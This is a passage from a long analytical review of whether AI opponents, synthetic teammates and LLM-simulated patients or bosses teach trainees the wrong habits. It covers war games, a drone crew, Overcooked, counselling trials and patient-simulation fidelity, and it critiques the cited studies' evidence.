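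Some of these habits may come from the models' training text. Panda and Reddie point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy, such as those by Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, are mainly about threats and resolve, and that there is much less writing on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model playing a Chinese general might therefore reason like an American deterrence theorist, and the officer would mistake this for Chinese doctrine. This explanation is plausible but untested. League and Dawson's results count somewhat against it, since the same training text did not produce nuclear war until the instructions changed.

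### No record of a future enemy

Researchers can compare a chess engine with millions of human games, but they have no such record for a war that has not happened. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula said at the event with Niewood that China has not recently fought a major regional war that the United States could watch. No two states have ever fought a nuclear war. Older wars show what earlier commanders did with earlier weapons, and an enemy's choices will also depend on what the officer's own side does.

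That leaves written doctrine, intelligence and expert opinion. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports that 47 experts gave 100 machine-generated war-game scenarios an average of 8.1 out of 10 for plausibility, and that the system's rulings on 25 historical war games agreed closely with those of human umpires. These checks are useful for a model that writes scenarios or umpires games, but they establish at most face validity for one that plays an enemy commander, because the experts don't know how a future enemy will act either.

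Defense One (2025) published an argument that AI is relatively safe in war games on familiar topics, where people can cross-check the results, and riskier on poorly understood ones. By that reasoning, a model could play a general in a well-documented past campaign more safely than it could play a Chinese commander in the 2030s.

As with simulated pilots, how much this matters depends on the exercise. An officer can practise planning under time pressure against any competent opponent. The danger comes when officers leave the game believing they know how a particular country would fight.

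### Human opponents have biases too

In most classrooms, if a language model doesn't play the Chinese general, another American officer does, and that officer also draws on American schooling and experience. The War College has its students study a Chinese attack from the Chinese side beforehand, but a course can only partly correct for this. League and Dawson add that human players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to control, and that war games push people to act more than real life does. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that human-designed scenarios tend to drift towards the worst case, so that "all roads lead to war".

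This is a strong reply to anyone who would reject AI opponents just because they differ from the real enemy. AI could also widen officers' experience. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a war-game designer judges that models now play a "decent (not perfect)" enemy team. Games with human players are usually run once or twice, while software can run a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions and enemy choices.

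A thousand games against one model may still contain only one style of thinking, as the pacifists and sociopaths in Lamparth's study suggest. Payne's three models differed a good deal from one another, so instructors would probably get more variety by changing the model, its goals and its deadlines than by changing a personality label. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that even a model able to mirror human decisions would capture how weird people are.

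### What officers carry away

No published study appears to have measured what officers learn from playing against a language model, or whether they command better or worse afterwards. Studies that compare models with people test the models' choices. At the War College, where the model only helped the umpires, Spahr and colleagues call the results "universally positive", but they report no test scores or comparison group. Air University, the Air Force's centre for officer education, still lists measuring learning objectives in war games as a problem to solve. The Marine Corps tournament will show who can beat one AI commander, and its winners may simply be the players who best learn that opponent's habits.

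The War College wants a game that can serve 400 students in 24 seminars. It could test one with the same kind of randomised trial that would suit fighter pilots. A model would play the enemy in half the seminars and people would in the other half. Umpires who did not know which seminars had trained against the model could then record how often the officers in each one misread an offer to negotiate, escalated unnecessarily or missed a deception.

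## A synthetic crew member in a drone team

The programs described so far play against the trainee. A program that acts as a teammate may teach the trainee habits of cooperation, such as whether to offer information or wait to be asked. The most thoroughly studied case is a software pilot that AFRL and Arizona State University tested in a three-member drone crew. Crews with this pilot scored about as well as crews of human beginners, but they exchanged less information. It is unknown whether the people in these crews later communicated differently with a human pilot.

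### Three roles and a text window

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe the task. The crew flies a simulated drone on 40-minute missions, most of which have 11 or 12 ground targets to photograph. The navigator plans the route, the pilot flies it and the photographer operates the camera. They communicate only by typed messages, which for each target should follow a set order:

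1. The navigator tells the pilot which target comes next and what limits on speed and altitude apply there.
2. The pilot and the photographer agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera.
3. The photographer tells the other two whether the photo is good, so that the pilot can fly on.

Timing matters because the drone keeps moving. In an earlier experiment on the same task, recipients opened a message an average of 10.5 seconds after it was sent. A question and its answer therefore took about 21 seconds, not counting the typing. Sending the information before a crewmate asks for it halves that delay. The researchers call sending information unasked "pushing" and asking for it "pulling". As all-human crews gain experience, they tend to push more and pull less.

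### A pilot with human limits

The developers aimed for a pilot with human limits rather than the best possible one. Myers (2016), in *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates*, argues that a trainee whose partner performs perfectly and without delay will learn to expect perfection in the field. The developers therefore built the agent in ACT-R, a software framework for modelling human thought, including the speed and limits of memory, attention and movement. The agent had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

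The agent imitated a human pilot even in how it chose the next point on the route. The pilot has to scroll forwards or backwards through an alphabetical list of 109 names. An ordinary program could determine the direction immediately, but the agent compared the current name with the target name letter by letter, recalling the alphabet in six chunks based on the phrasing of the alphabet song. It also moved the mouse at human speed and could not read a message while it was working the flight controls.

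The agent read each message one word at a time and updated its model of the situation. It also tracked obligations, such as having to answer a crewmate's question. To write a message, it chose a stored sentence and filled in one or two blanks. This let it answer questions and ask for what it needed to fly, but it was much worse at anticipating what its crewmates would need from it and when.

The agent also struggled with loosely worded messages, so the researchers told its crewmates how to word them. The photographer was told to type "Raise altitude above 3000 for H-area", not "A>3000". A human crew might well adopt such shorthand to save time, so the instructions may have discouraged a useful habit before the first mission. Even with this help, the agent took more than ten years and millions of dollars to develop.

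### Thirty crews

The main experiment compared three types of crew, with ten crews of each type. Each crew flew five missions. The pilot was the agent, a human beginner like the other two members, or an experimenter who followed a script for asking for and sending information at the right moments. Crews started each mission with 1,000 points and lost points for faults such as missed targets. The table gives averages.

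| Measure | Agent as pilot | Beginner as pilot | Expert as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 5.5, 5.8 | 14.2, 7.4 | 17.9, 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The difference in mission score between the agent's crews and the beginners' crews was not statistically significant. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) describe the two as performing equally well at the mission level, though the agent's crews handled individual targets less efficiently. The agent's crews also scored lower in the last mission than in the first, while the expert's crews improved. The agent stopped responding in four missions, and the researchers estimated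 the missing scores statistically.

In 120 test runs with simple programs as crewmates, the agent's own score averaged 889, higher than that of human beginners. With people as crewmates, the agent scored 608. Breakdowns may explain some of the drop, but it suggests that working with people was harder for the agent than flying.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that the agent's crews relied more on pulling information than on pushing it. The counts only partly support this, because these crews sent the fewest updates but also asked the fewest questions. They asked fewer in their first mission than the beginners' crews did in their last, which left little room for the usual decline. It seems safer to say that they both pulled and pushed less information than the other crews. The published averages also appear to cover the whole crew, in which case some of the missing updates are ones the agent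 failed to send.

Still, such a pilot could plausibly change its crewmates' behaviour. If it never announces when it is about to leave for the next target, the photographer has to ask every time, and after five missions asking is routine. If it also makes no use of the navigator's early warnings about difficult targets, the navigator gains nothing by sending them and may stop. With a human pilot later on, the photographer's habit would waste a few seconds, but the navigator's silence could leave the pilot unprepared. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on remote crews, likewise attributes poorer shared awareness in mixed crews to agents' failure to anticipate, especially when something unexpected happens.

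People may also change their behaviour just because they believe that a crewmate is a machine. In an earlier experiment with 20 crews, all the pilots were human, but the researchers told half the crews that theirs was software. Those crews made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other crews, although the difference could be due to chance. They also rated their pilots more highly, while the two groups' mission scores were almost identical. (Asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90% said yes, but the question invited that answer.)

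Myers concludes from the main experiment that the agent "maintained" the effectiveness of training, because navigators and photographers performed about as well with it as with a human beginner. This conclusion rests on finding no significant difference between the crew types, with ten crews of each. The same weak standard made the Dutch fighter opponents look better than the evidence warranted. The researchers also took every measurement while the agent was in the crew, so the scores might not show whether its crewmates had lost the habit of warning the pilot.

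### Collisions in a video-game kitchen

It is easier to see people adjusting to a program in a much simpler task, such as the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* in which players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points.

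They trained some agents purely by self-play, with copies of themselves as partners. A small example in their paper shows why self-play suits competition better than cooperation. In a competitive game, the agent picks the move that guarantees it at least 3 points even if its opponent plays well, and it gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it picks the move that would earn them both 8 if its partner played perfectly, but both get 1 if the human does something else.

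Agents trained with copies also develop rigid conventions, because a copy always knows what to expect. In a cramped kitchen, one such convention led to collisions like this:

1. The agent picks up a soup. The quickest way to deliver it is to step right, step down and hand it over. Going down first takes one more action.
2. The human is standing in the top right corner, where the agent needs to go.
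3. The agent tries to step right and is blocked. It keeps insisting on this route instead of taking the slightly longer one.
4. The human moves out of the corner, and the agent delivers the soup.
5. After a while, the human learns to stay out of that corner whenever the agent is about to deliver.

The human has learned a habit that raises the score with this partner. Another person would probably walk round, so the habit would be useless with them and might send the human out of the way for nothing. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents of this type moved as if everyone would go round in one direction for a given job, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

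Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with a model of human play, based on about 16 recorded games between people in each kitchen. This agent was more flexible. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it usually adapted to the human's route when carrying onions, though it still kept to the shorter path when fetching soup. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall, leading in three kitchens and roughly matching the best of the others in two.

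Its advantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because real people worked out how to get good results from the rigid agents. A trainee's scores with such an agent may rise because of a similar workaround.

### Newer partners

Researchers have since built agents that adjust to their partners during play. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played eight consecutive rounds with each of several agents, and half of them preferred the one that adapted. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) trained an agent to steer its team towards patterns of play that had scored well in simulation. Ten people played alone with the agents, and another 20 played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. In a kitchen laid out like an assembly line, people playing alone averaged 251 points with the steering agent, compared with 217 and 174 with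 two agents trained on a wide variety of simulated partners. The steering agent did significantly better than both in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. People still trusted machine teammates less than human ones.

An AI partner that is easy to work with can also leave a gap in training. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports experiments with a cooking game in which pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked out a shared strategy. People with an AI partner performed at a constant level, and they increasingly delivered the dishes themselves and left the onions to the AI. Their results did not suffer, but they got less practice in agreeing with a stranger on who does what, which is much of what a new crew has to do.

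Language models solve one of the drone agent's problems, because they can understand "A>3000", but they may not be able to develop shorthand with human teammates. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) describes a communication game in which partners alternated as director and matcher for 50 rounds, without being told whether the other was human. Pairs of people formed conventions, and so did pairs of models, but mixed pairs did not.

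These studies judge a partner by scores and ratings during play. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for example, 73 people played one short game with each of six types of agent and rated whether it "frequently got in my way". Such ratings can reveal an annoying partner, but not how someone will act with their next human partner.

### Do the habits last?

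No published study appears to have put people who trained with the software pilot into a crew with a new human pilot. The nearest equivalent is *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (Chang, Jensen and colleagues, 2024), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. The researchers adapted Overcooked so that a waiter who knows what the customers like has to direct a chef who knows which ingredients are left. One group of waiters practised with a human chef for 75 minutes, a second with a program that imitated human chefs, and a third with a program that followed orders by fixed rules. A fourth group had no practice. All the waiters then played three games with each of two human chefs.

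During practice, the waiters with human chefs scored highest. With the new chefs, the four groups did not differ significantly, and the waiters who had practised did no better than those who hadn't. Because even practice with a human had no measurable benefit, the study cannot show whether practice with a program was just as good or did harm. Judging by the statistics, the comparison included only 33 waiters. The waiters could also watch replays of the chef's work during practice but not in the test, so they may have learned to rely on information they no longer had.

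In a test for drone crews, researchers would randomly assign navigators and photographers to practise with the agent, with a human pilot or not at all. Each would then fly several missions with a new human pilot who did not know how they had trained. Researchers could detect negative transfer by comparing the groups that practised with the one that did not. Several missions would show whether a habit lasts, since one that disappears within ten minutes matters little. Researchers would have to count updates and questions for each person separately, and give every group the same instructions on how to write messages. Chang and colleagues also recommend checking that trainees have learned the task before testing them, and designing scenarios in which teammates have to rely on one another.

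Cooke and colleagues already have a measure of timing that would suit such a test, although their report does not give its results for the software pilot. Let I be the time when the navigator sends the information about a target, N the time when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and F the time when the photographer reports a good photo. Then:

coordination score = (F − I) / (F − N)

If these happen at 0, 60 and 90 seconds, the score is 90/30 = 3. A score below 1 means the negotiation came before the information, which is the wrong order. A navigator used to waiting for questions would send the information later, and the score would fall towards 1.

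### Teaching by example

The same experiment also suggests that a program could teach good habits. Only the expert pilot's crews improved their mission scores significantly, and their navigators lost far fewer points than those who flew with a beginner. Cooke and colleagues propose building an agent that behaves like this expert, asking for each piece of information when it is due and passing on its own in good time. The crew would learn coordination from the agent's example, without explicit instruction.

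This is plausible, and a program could follow such a script more reliably than most people. But the expert was present in every mission the researchers scored. A navigator who gets a well-timed question about every target may come to depend on those questions, as a trainee surgeon may depend on step-by-step prompts. The agent would probably have to gradually ask fewer questions as the crew improved.

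A software pilot could also be made deliberately difficult to work with. According to the National Academies' review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), deliberately disrupting a team's work during training can make the team more flexible, and has sometimes worked better than teaching members one another's jobs. The pilot could answer promptly on one mission and late on the next, or miss a message, so that its crewmates don't settle into a routine that suits only one kind of pilot.

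## Novice counsellors who practised on simulated patients

Counsellors have little evidence of how well they are doing except the client's replies. When a language model plays the client, those replies depend partly on the instructions it was given, so a novice may learn whatever those instructions happen to encourage.

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind of practice with 94 novices. After a single session, novices who had only chatted with simulated patients showed less empathy in their messages than at the start, while those who had also received AI feedback on their messages showed no such decline. The trial gives good evidence that feedback affected empathy, but much weaker evidence that practice without feedback did harm.

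### Patients and feedback built with experts

The patients ran on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Experienced counsellors wrote the scenarios from cases they had met in their own work. They also tried the patients out in conversation and supplied principles to make them behave more like real ones. The trial used three patients:

1. A 35-year-old man who is estranged from his parents feels abandoned after the holidays.
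2. A 35-year-old veteran, in therapy by court order, wants to be reunited with his children and blames everyone else for his problems.
3. Jane, a young adult with low mood, grew up in the shadow of an athletic twin and doesn't talk much.

All three simulated patients had instructions to reply in one to three sentences, to show little insight into their problems and to doubt or hesitate over the counsellor's suggestions. None of the instructions covered how to respond to empathy.

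The simulated patients had high face validity. Other counsellors had rated them at least 6 out of 7 for readiness as training partners, and at least 88 of the 94 novices found each one authentic.

The feedback came from a different model, a version of Llama 2 that researchers had trained further on counselling transcripts with experts' comments. It classified each of the novice's messages by skill and marked what was good or needed work. For a weak message, it explained what the counsellor should aim for at that point and drafted an alternative. For example, when one novice asked whether the patient's parents had seen his efforts, the model proposed asking the patient to describe how he had been trying to show them. Novices saw the feedback only after sending a message, so they had to attempt every reply themselves.

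### One session, scored by software

The novices were people in the United States and Britain with some background in fields such as psychology or social work and less than a year of counselling experience. Each spent 75 minutes online. After a five-minute tutorial, they chatted by text with the lonely man for 10 minutes, which gave a starting score. They then practised with the veteran for 20 minutes, and half of them, chosen at random, could open the feedback whenever they liked. Finally, they chatted with Jane for 10 minutes without feedback, which gave the second score.

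Software did the scoring. For each skill, a program called a classifier judged every message the novice had sent, and the score was a simple proportion:

score = messages that use the skill well / all messages by the novice

For suggestions, the classifier counted the inappropriate ones, so a lower score was better. Three experts labelled 370 messages from the trial to check the classifiers. On empathy, the classifier matched the experts' majority verdict 81% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 79% of the time. Reflections, in which the counsellor restates what the client has said, were harder to classify. That classifier was right about 90% of messages, but because strong reflections are rare, it could have reached that figure while missing many of them. It scored 0.56 out of 1 on a stricter measure, which combines the share of strong reflections it found with the share of its finds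 that were correct.

The table shows how each group changed between the first chat and the last, in percentage points. The effect size, d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Share of messages with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (d = −0.52) | +5.4 (d = 0.23) | 15.0 (d = 0.72) |
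| Strong reflections | +1.4 (d = 0.18) | +3.7 (d = 0.32) | 2.3 (d = 0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (d = 0.12) | +6.6 (d = 0.36) | 4.1 (d = 0.22) |
| Inappropriate suggestions | −5.9 (d = −0.39) | −5.5 (d = −0.28) | 0.4 (d = 0.02) |

The last column is the most reliable because the counsellors were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. It shows that feedback had a large benefit for empathy and practically none for suggestions, which improved about equally in both groups.

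The paper also attributes the gains in reflections and questions to feedback, and reports them in its introduction as d = 0.32 to 0.39. The evidence for this is weaker. The two groups did not differ significantly on either skill, and the gains within the feedback group (p = 0.034 and 0.018) are not significant after the paper's correction for 21 comparisons.

### What the patients' replies taught

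Louie and colleagues propose that the novices adapted to how the patients responded. Novices made fewer bad suggestions because the patients resisted suggestions. Those without feedback also gradually stopped offering empathy, because the patients responded the same way whether or not the novices showed it.

Two invented exchanges show how this could happen. In the first, the lonely man writes that everyone he knows was with family over the holidays. The novice suggests ringing his parents, and he replies that they wouldn't pick up. The novice suggests joining a club, and he doubts that anyone there would want to talk to him. After a third refusal, the novice stops offering solutions and asks what the holiday was like.

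In the second invented exchange, the man makes the same complaint and the novice answers, "That sounds really lonely." He replies that he just sat there with the television on. A few minutes later, the novice leaves out the sympathy and asks what he did on the day itself. He replies that he watched television and nobody called. The question without sympathy was quicker to type and drew out just as much information.

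The novice learned something useful from the first exchange but a wrong lesson from the second. A real client might have said less and less to a counsellor who only asked for facts. An expert who read either conversation could find every reply believable, because the fault is visible only when someone compares how the same patient answers a warm message and a cold one. This may be why the high ratings for realism did not reveal the fault.

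The simulated patients' resistance seems to have discouraged bad suggestions without teaching novices what to do instead. When the researchers asked novices what they had done well in the last chat, 48% of those who had practised alone mentioned suggestions, compared with 14% of those who had received feedback. Many still thought their job was to solve the patient's problem, though they now meant to gather more information first. Some said they had kept rephrasing the same solution to win the patient over. The feedback group had alternatives to copy, and novices who received more examples of strong empathy during practice scored higher on empathy afterwards.

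The explanation fits the results well, particularly the matching fall in inappropriate suggestions. But Louie and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, and they did not vary how the patients responded. A language model may also respond warmly to empathy without being instructed to. A direct test would randomly assign novices to two versions of the same patient, one of which opens up only when the counsellor shows empathy.

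### Did practice alone do harm?

Every novice met the three patients in the same order, so the fall in empathy could have come from the last patient, Jane, instead of the practice. Louie and colleagues note that Jane was less emotionally forthcoming, which may have led novices to ask for information instead of responding to feelings. If Jane lowered everyone's score by 5 points, practice alone would account for a fall of only 4.6 points, and practice with feedback would have produced a rise of 10.4. The difference between the groups would still be 15 points, because both met Jane.

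Fatigue is another possible cause. By the last chat the novices had spent half an hour typing to someone in distress, and a tired person may well drop sympathy first. Their own ratings give this little support. On a seven-point scale, average effort was 4.8, 5.4 and 4.8 across the three chats, and frustration was 3.6, 3.9 and 3.5. The feedback group also had comments to read, yet its empathy did not fall. However, the published ratings combine the two groups and cover how demanding the patient was, not how tired the novices felt. Reading the feedback may also have given that group a break from the conversation.

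A group that did something else for those 20 minutes would have helped to separate these explanations. Louie and colleagues argue that a true control group is difficult in so short a session, because everyone has to chat with AI patients before and after to be measured. Without such a group, the trial cannot establish negative transfer, because people who had not practised might have scored just as low with Jane.

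The scoring probably favoured the feedback group. The classifiers and the feedback model both learned from the same collection of annotated transcripts, so both reflect the same annotators' judgement of good empathy. Novices who read the feedback had in effect seen the scoring criteria. This could have enlarged the difference between the groups, though it doesn't explain why empathy fell in the other group.

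More empathy also counts as better in the score, and some novices thought the same was true of the feedback. One said the program kept telling them to "regurgitate" the patient's feelings. Another, who had experience with substance use, thought the veteran's case warranted concern about his family and a call to child protection, and found the program's empathetic alternatives "a little scary". A trainee who followed that feedback could score well while neglecting a child's safety.

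Finally, novices who drop empathy because a program ignores it might pick it up again once a person responds to it, or they might carry the habit over. The trial cannot show which, because its last test used another simulated patient, and counsellors do less to steer a conversation with a simulated client than with a fellow student playing one (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026, *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*).

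### Confidence and skill

Novices who practised without feedback became more confident in skills such as listening, open questions and reflecting feelings, even though their measured empathy fell in the same session. Their confidence rose by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7 (d = 0.44). Louie and colleagues also ranked all participants by confidence and by measured skill, then compared the two ranks. On average, the novices without feedback went from 11.6 percentile points underconfident to 5.7 points overconfident. The feedback group's confidence in these skills barely changed, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

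The least skilled novices overestimated themselves most, particularly at giving suggestions. (Some of this pattern appears whenever researchers compare two imprecise scores, because the lowest scorers include people who were merely unlucky that day.)

Trainees can become more confident without any practice. In *The effect of AI-enabled virtual patient simulation on training outcomes and insecurities*, Cecil, Kokje and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 87 psychology students and trainee psychotherapists to one of two courses. One group held four conversations with AI patients and received automated feedback after each. The other watched four videos of role-played therapy sessions. The first group rated their own competence more highly and felt less insecure after the course, but they improved no more than the group that watched videos. The study didn't measure either group's skills. Many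 trials of simulated patients rely on such self-ratings, which would not have shown the fall in empathy that Louie and colleagues found.

### From simulated patients to people

A later classroom study used the same feedback model for longer. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) followed 25 psychotherapy students who practised aloud with simulated patients over five weeks. After each session, the software randomly chose whether the review included AI feedback and whether students reflected on individual replies or on the session as a whole.

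Students rated feedback combined with reflection on individual replies highest for its value to their learning, at an average of 5.9 out of 7. Reflection on the whole session without feedback averaged 4.6. Yet the share of strong questions in the next session was about 13 percentage points lower after the top-rated review than after whole-session reflection. The researchers suggest that students were trying approaches the classifiers didn't measure, which is plausible because the course had moved on from basic listening skills. The difference could also be due to chance, since the study compared three kinds of review with the baseline on four skills. In addition, a software fault affected about half the baseline sessions. None of the reviews had a significant effect on empathy, so the classroom study did not reproduce the trial's main benefit.

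One patient in that course, a young woman with suicidal thoughts called Katrina, was instructed to open up gradually if the therapist showed empathy and patience. The trial's patients had no instructions of this kind. The researchers did not test whether students learned more from Katrina than from the other patients, and they again scored skill only in conversations with simulated patients.

The best evidence on whether simulated practice transfers to conversations with people comes from medicine. In *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied 51 clinicians and students in medicine, nursing and related fields. Before and after training, each participant had a video conversation with an actor playing a patient with advanced cancer. For training, one group spent 30 minutes practising with SOPHIE, an AI patient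 with a face and voice, and received feedback on their performance. The other group spent the same time reading about the same skills.

Neither the actors nor the four outside raters knew who had trained with the program, and the raters watched the recordings without knowing which conversation came first. On a scale from 0 to 1, empathy improved by 0.07 more in the SOPHIE group than in the reading group, and the overall score by 0.09 more. Both gains were modest but statistically significant, and they appeared with human-played patients whom the trainees had not practised on.

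This makes it hard to argue that simulated patients inherently erode empathy. However, everyone in the SOPHIE group received feedback, so the trial did not test practice without it. SOPHIE also tries to recognise when a trainee uses one of the target skills and can adjust the patient's reply and facial expression accordingly, which may be an important difference from the text patients.

Haut and colleagues compared AI practice with reading, not with practice on people. Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation*, compared an AI patient with actors, but used medical students' ratings of their own skills as the measure. As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have followed trainee counsellors from simulated patients to real clients.

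### A boss who says yes too easily

Asking for a pay rise is another conversation in which the other person's reactions matter. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) built an AI coach called Trucey to help people prepare to ask. The user describes their boss's personality, gets advice, and then rehearses the conversation with Trucey playing the boss. In an experiment, 267 people used Trucey, ordinary ChatGPT or a written handbook to prepare to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off.

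Fear of negotiating fell by 0.19 points on a five-point scale with Trucey and rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT. The paper reports this difference as significant, but its test statistic of 1.8 is below the usual two-sided threshold of about 2. Trucey reduced fear no more than the handbook did, and the handbook improved people's sense of competence and control more. No participants went on to negotiate with a real boss or a person playing one.

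The researchers also interviewed 15 people, who tried Trucey at length. Five accepted the idea of rehearsing with AI but found Trucey too "agreeable", even though the developers had set up the simulated boss to be mean and resistant. They asked for "stricter pushbacks" because they expected a real boss to frustrate them. Another six rejected AI rehearsal altogether, and one of them objected that it couldn't prepare someone for panicking or freezing in the real conversation.

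Some novice counsellors had the opposite complaint. One thought that the patient was stuck in a loop of polite refusals, whereas most real people would soon pretend to like an idea to end the discussion. Making Trucey's boss equally stubborn would not solve the problem, because constant refusal teaches an employee as little about which arguments work as constant agreement does. The boss has to yield only to good arguments, just as a simulated patient has to respond differently to warm and cold counsellors.

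## How closely language models imitate patients and pupils

The counselling trial suggested that simulated patients can seem authentic and still teach the wrong thing. Researchers have therefore begun to compare what models write with what people said in the same situation. The models convey the facts of a medical case fairly well, but many give replies that are too long and too neat. Models that play pupils have a more basic fault, which is that they often correct their mistakes as soon as a teacher objects.

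### Building a simulated patient

Before the conversation starts, the developer gives the model a written description of the case. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one about a woman who has coughed up green phlegm for years, has smoked one or two packs a day for 40 years and works in a grocery store. The instructions tell the model to open with the main complaint and to mention other symptoms only when the doctor asks or they become relevant. The model must reply that she doesn't know if the case lists a detail as unknown to the patient, but it may make up details that the original conversation never covered.

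In a long conversation, a model may contradict what it wrote earlier, so the software sends it the 10 most recent messages and a summary of the patient's symptoms, her mood, and what she has and hasn't yet disclosed. The software updates this summary every four questions.

In this design the model is still given the whole case, including what the patient should hold back. *MedEasy* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that withholds most of the case from the model playing the patient. Another model sorts the student's question into up to three of 31 categories, such as family history, and the patient model receives only the facts filed under those categories. Examination and test results come straight from the case file, so neither model can invent them.

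A psychiatric patient may also keep something back until the doctor has earned some trust. Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, attach two conditions to each hidden fact. Suppose that a patient has secretly stopped taking his tablets. An exchange would run roughly like this:

1. The doctor says something. The software raises the patient's trust if the remark was considerate, lowers it if it was dismissive and otherwise leaves it alone.
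2. The software checks whether the doctor has met the fact's opening condition, such as asking about medication, and whether trust has reached the required level.
3. A learning algorithm chooses how the patient will react. It can combine seven feelings, four attitudes to the doctor, eight kinds of reply and three strengths, which makes 7 × 4 × 8 × 3 = 672 possible reactions.
4. The language model receives the chosen reaction and only those hidden facts that the doctor has unlocked, then writes the reply.

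The model can't reveal a fact it hasn't been given, and a cold doctor will learn less than a warm one. The counselling patients had no such rule. However, the rule creates a new way to game the exercise, since a student could add a sympathetic phrase to every question until the patient talks.

### Ten models answer the same doctors

Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues took 1,095 pairs of a doctor's remark and a patient's reply from transcripts of 21 interviews about respiratory complaints, in which people had played the patients. They gave the doctors' remarks one at a time to ten models and collected the replies. Every model therefore faced the same questions as the person playing the patient, but the next question stayed the same even if the model had already answered it.

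Two replies can say the same thing in different words, so the researchers compared them with embeddings. An embedding program turns a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the measure is how nearly two arrows point the same way:

similarity = (h · m) / (|h| × |m|)

Here h is the list for the person's reply and m is the list for the model's. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |h| and |m| are the lengths of the arrows. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Arrows that point in the same direction score 1.

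On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to what the people had said. Mixtral-8x7B, an older model, was clearly the furthest away, and the rest differed little. The researchers also used the formula to compare each reply with the doctor's remark just before it, to see how closely a speaker sticks to the question.

The table gives the main differences in style. The last column is inference, because the study involved no students.

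| Feature of the replies | People | Models | What a student might fail to practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per turn | 12.9 | 11.8 to 89.7 | Drawing out a short or vague answer |
| Similarity to the doctor's last remark | 0.60 | 0.67 to 0.73 | Noticing that the patient has not answered, and returning to the question |
| Interjections per turn, such as "um" and "well" | 1.12 | 0.48 to 0.96 | Hearing hesitation as a sign that there is more to say |
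| Emotionally neutral replies | 69% | About 51% on average | Detecting worry that the patient doesn't put into words |

The models differed most in length. GPT-4o averaged 11.8 words and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.2, about the same as people. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged between 36 and 41 words, and Mixtral averaged nearly 90. The wordier models were also smoother than they appear in the table. People used an interjection about every 12 words, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used one about every 40.

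A real patient may tell a student that he has been short of breath for "a while now." The student then has to find out whether he means weeks or years, perhaps by asking whether he could still climb the stairs at Christmas. If a language model plays him and its case description includes "two years", its answer will probably be two years, with the added detail that the breathlessness is worse in the mornings, so the student gets a complete history without having to ask follow-up questions.

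The finding on sticking to the question is harder to interpret. All ten models scored higher than people, and a second embedding program, trained on clinical text, gave the same result. But a patient who replies "yeah" to a question about night-time coughing has answered it fully, even though the two texts have little in common. So part of the gap may come from models answering in full sentences rather than from people wandering off the subject. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Mixtral, the wordiest model, scored closest to people on the clinical program.

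Another program scored the emotions, and it labelled 13.5% of the people's replies as disgust. The interviews were about coughing, so it may have counted some mentions of phlegm as disgust.

In all these comparisons, the people in the transcripts were playing a part. Someone who has agreed to play a patient usually wants the interview to work, and may answer more clearly than a real patient who is frightened, deaf or ashamed of smoking. If so, the models are even less like real patients than the figures suggest. For emotion, the models may be closer to real patients than the figures suggest, because a person who really can't breathe may show more fear than someone pretending.

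### What medical students notice

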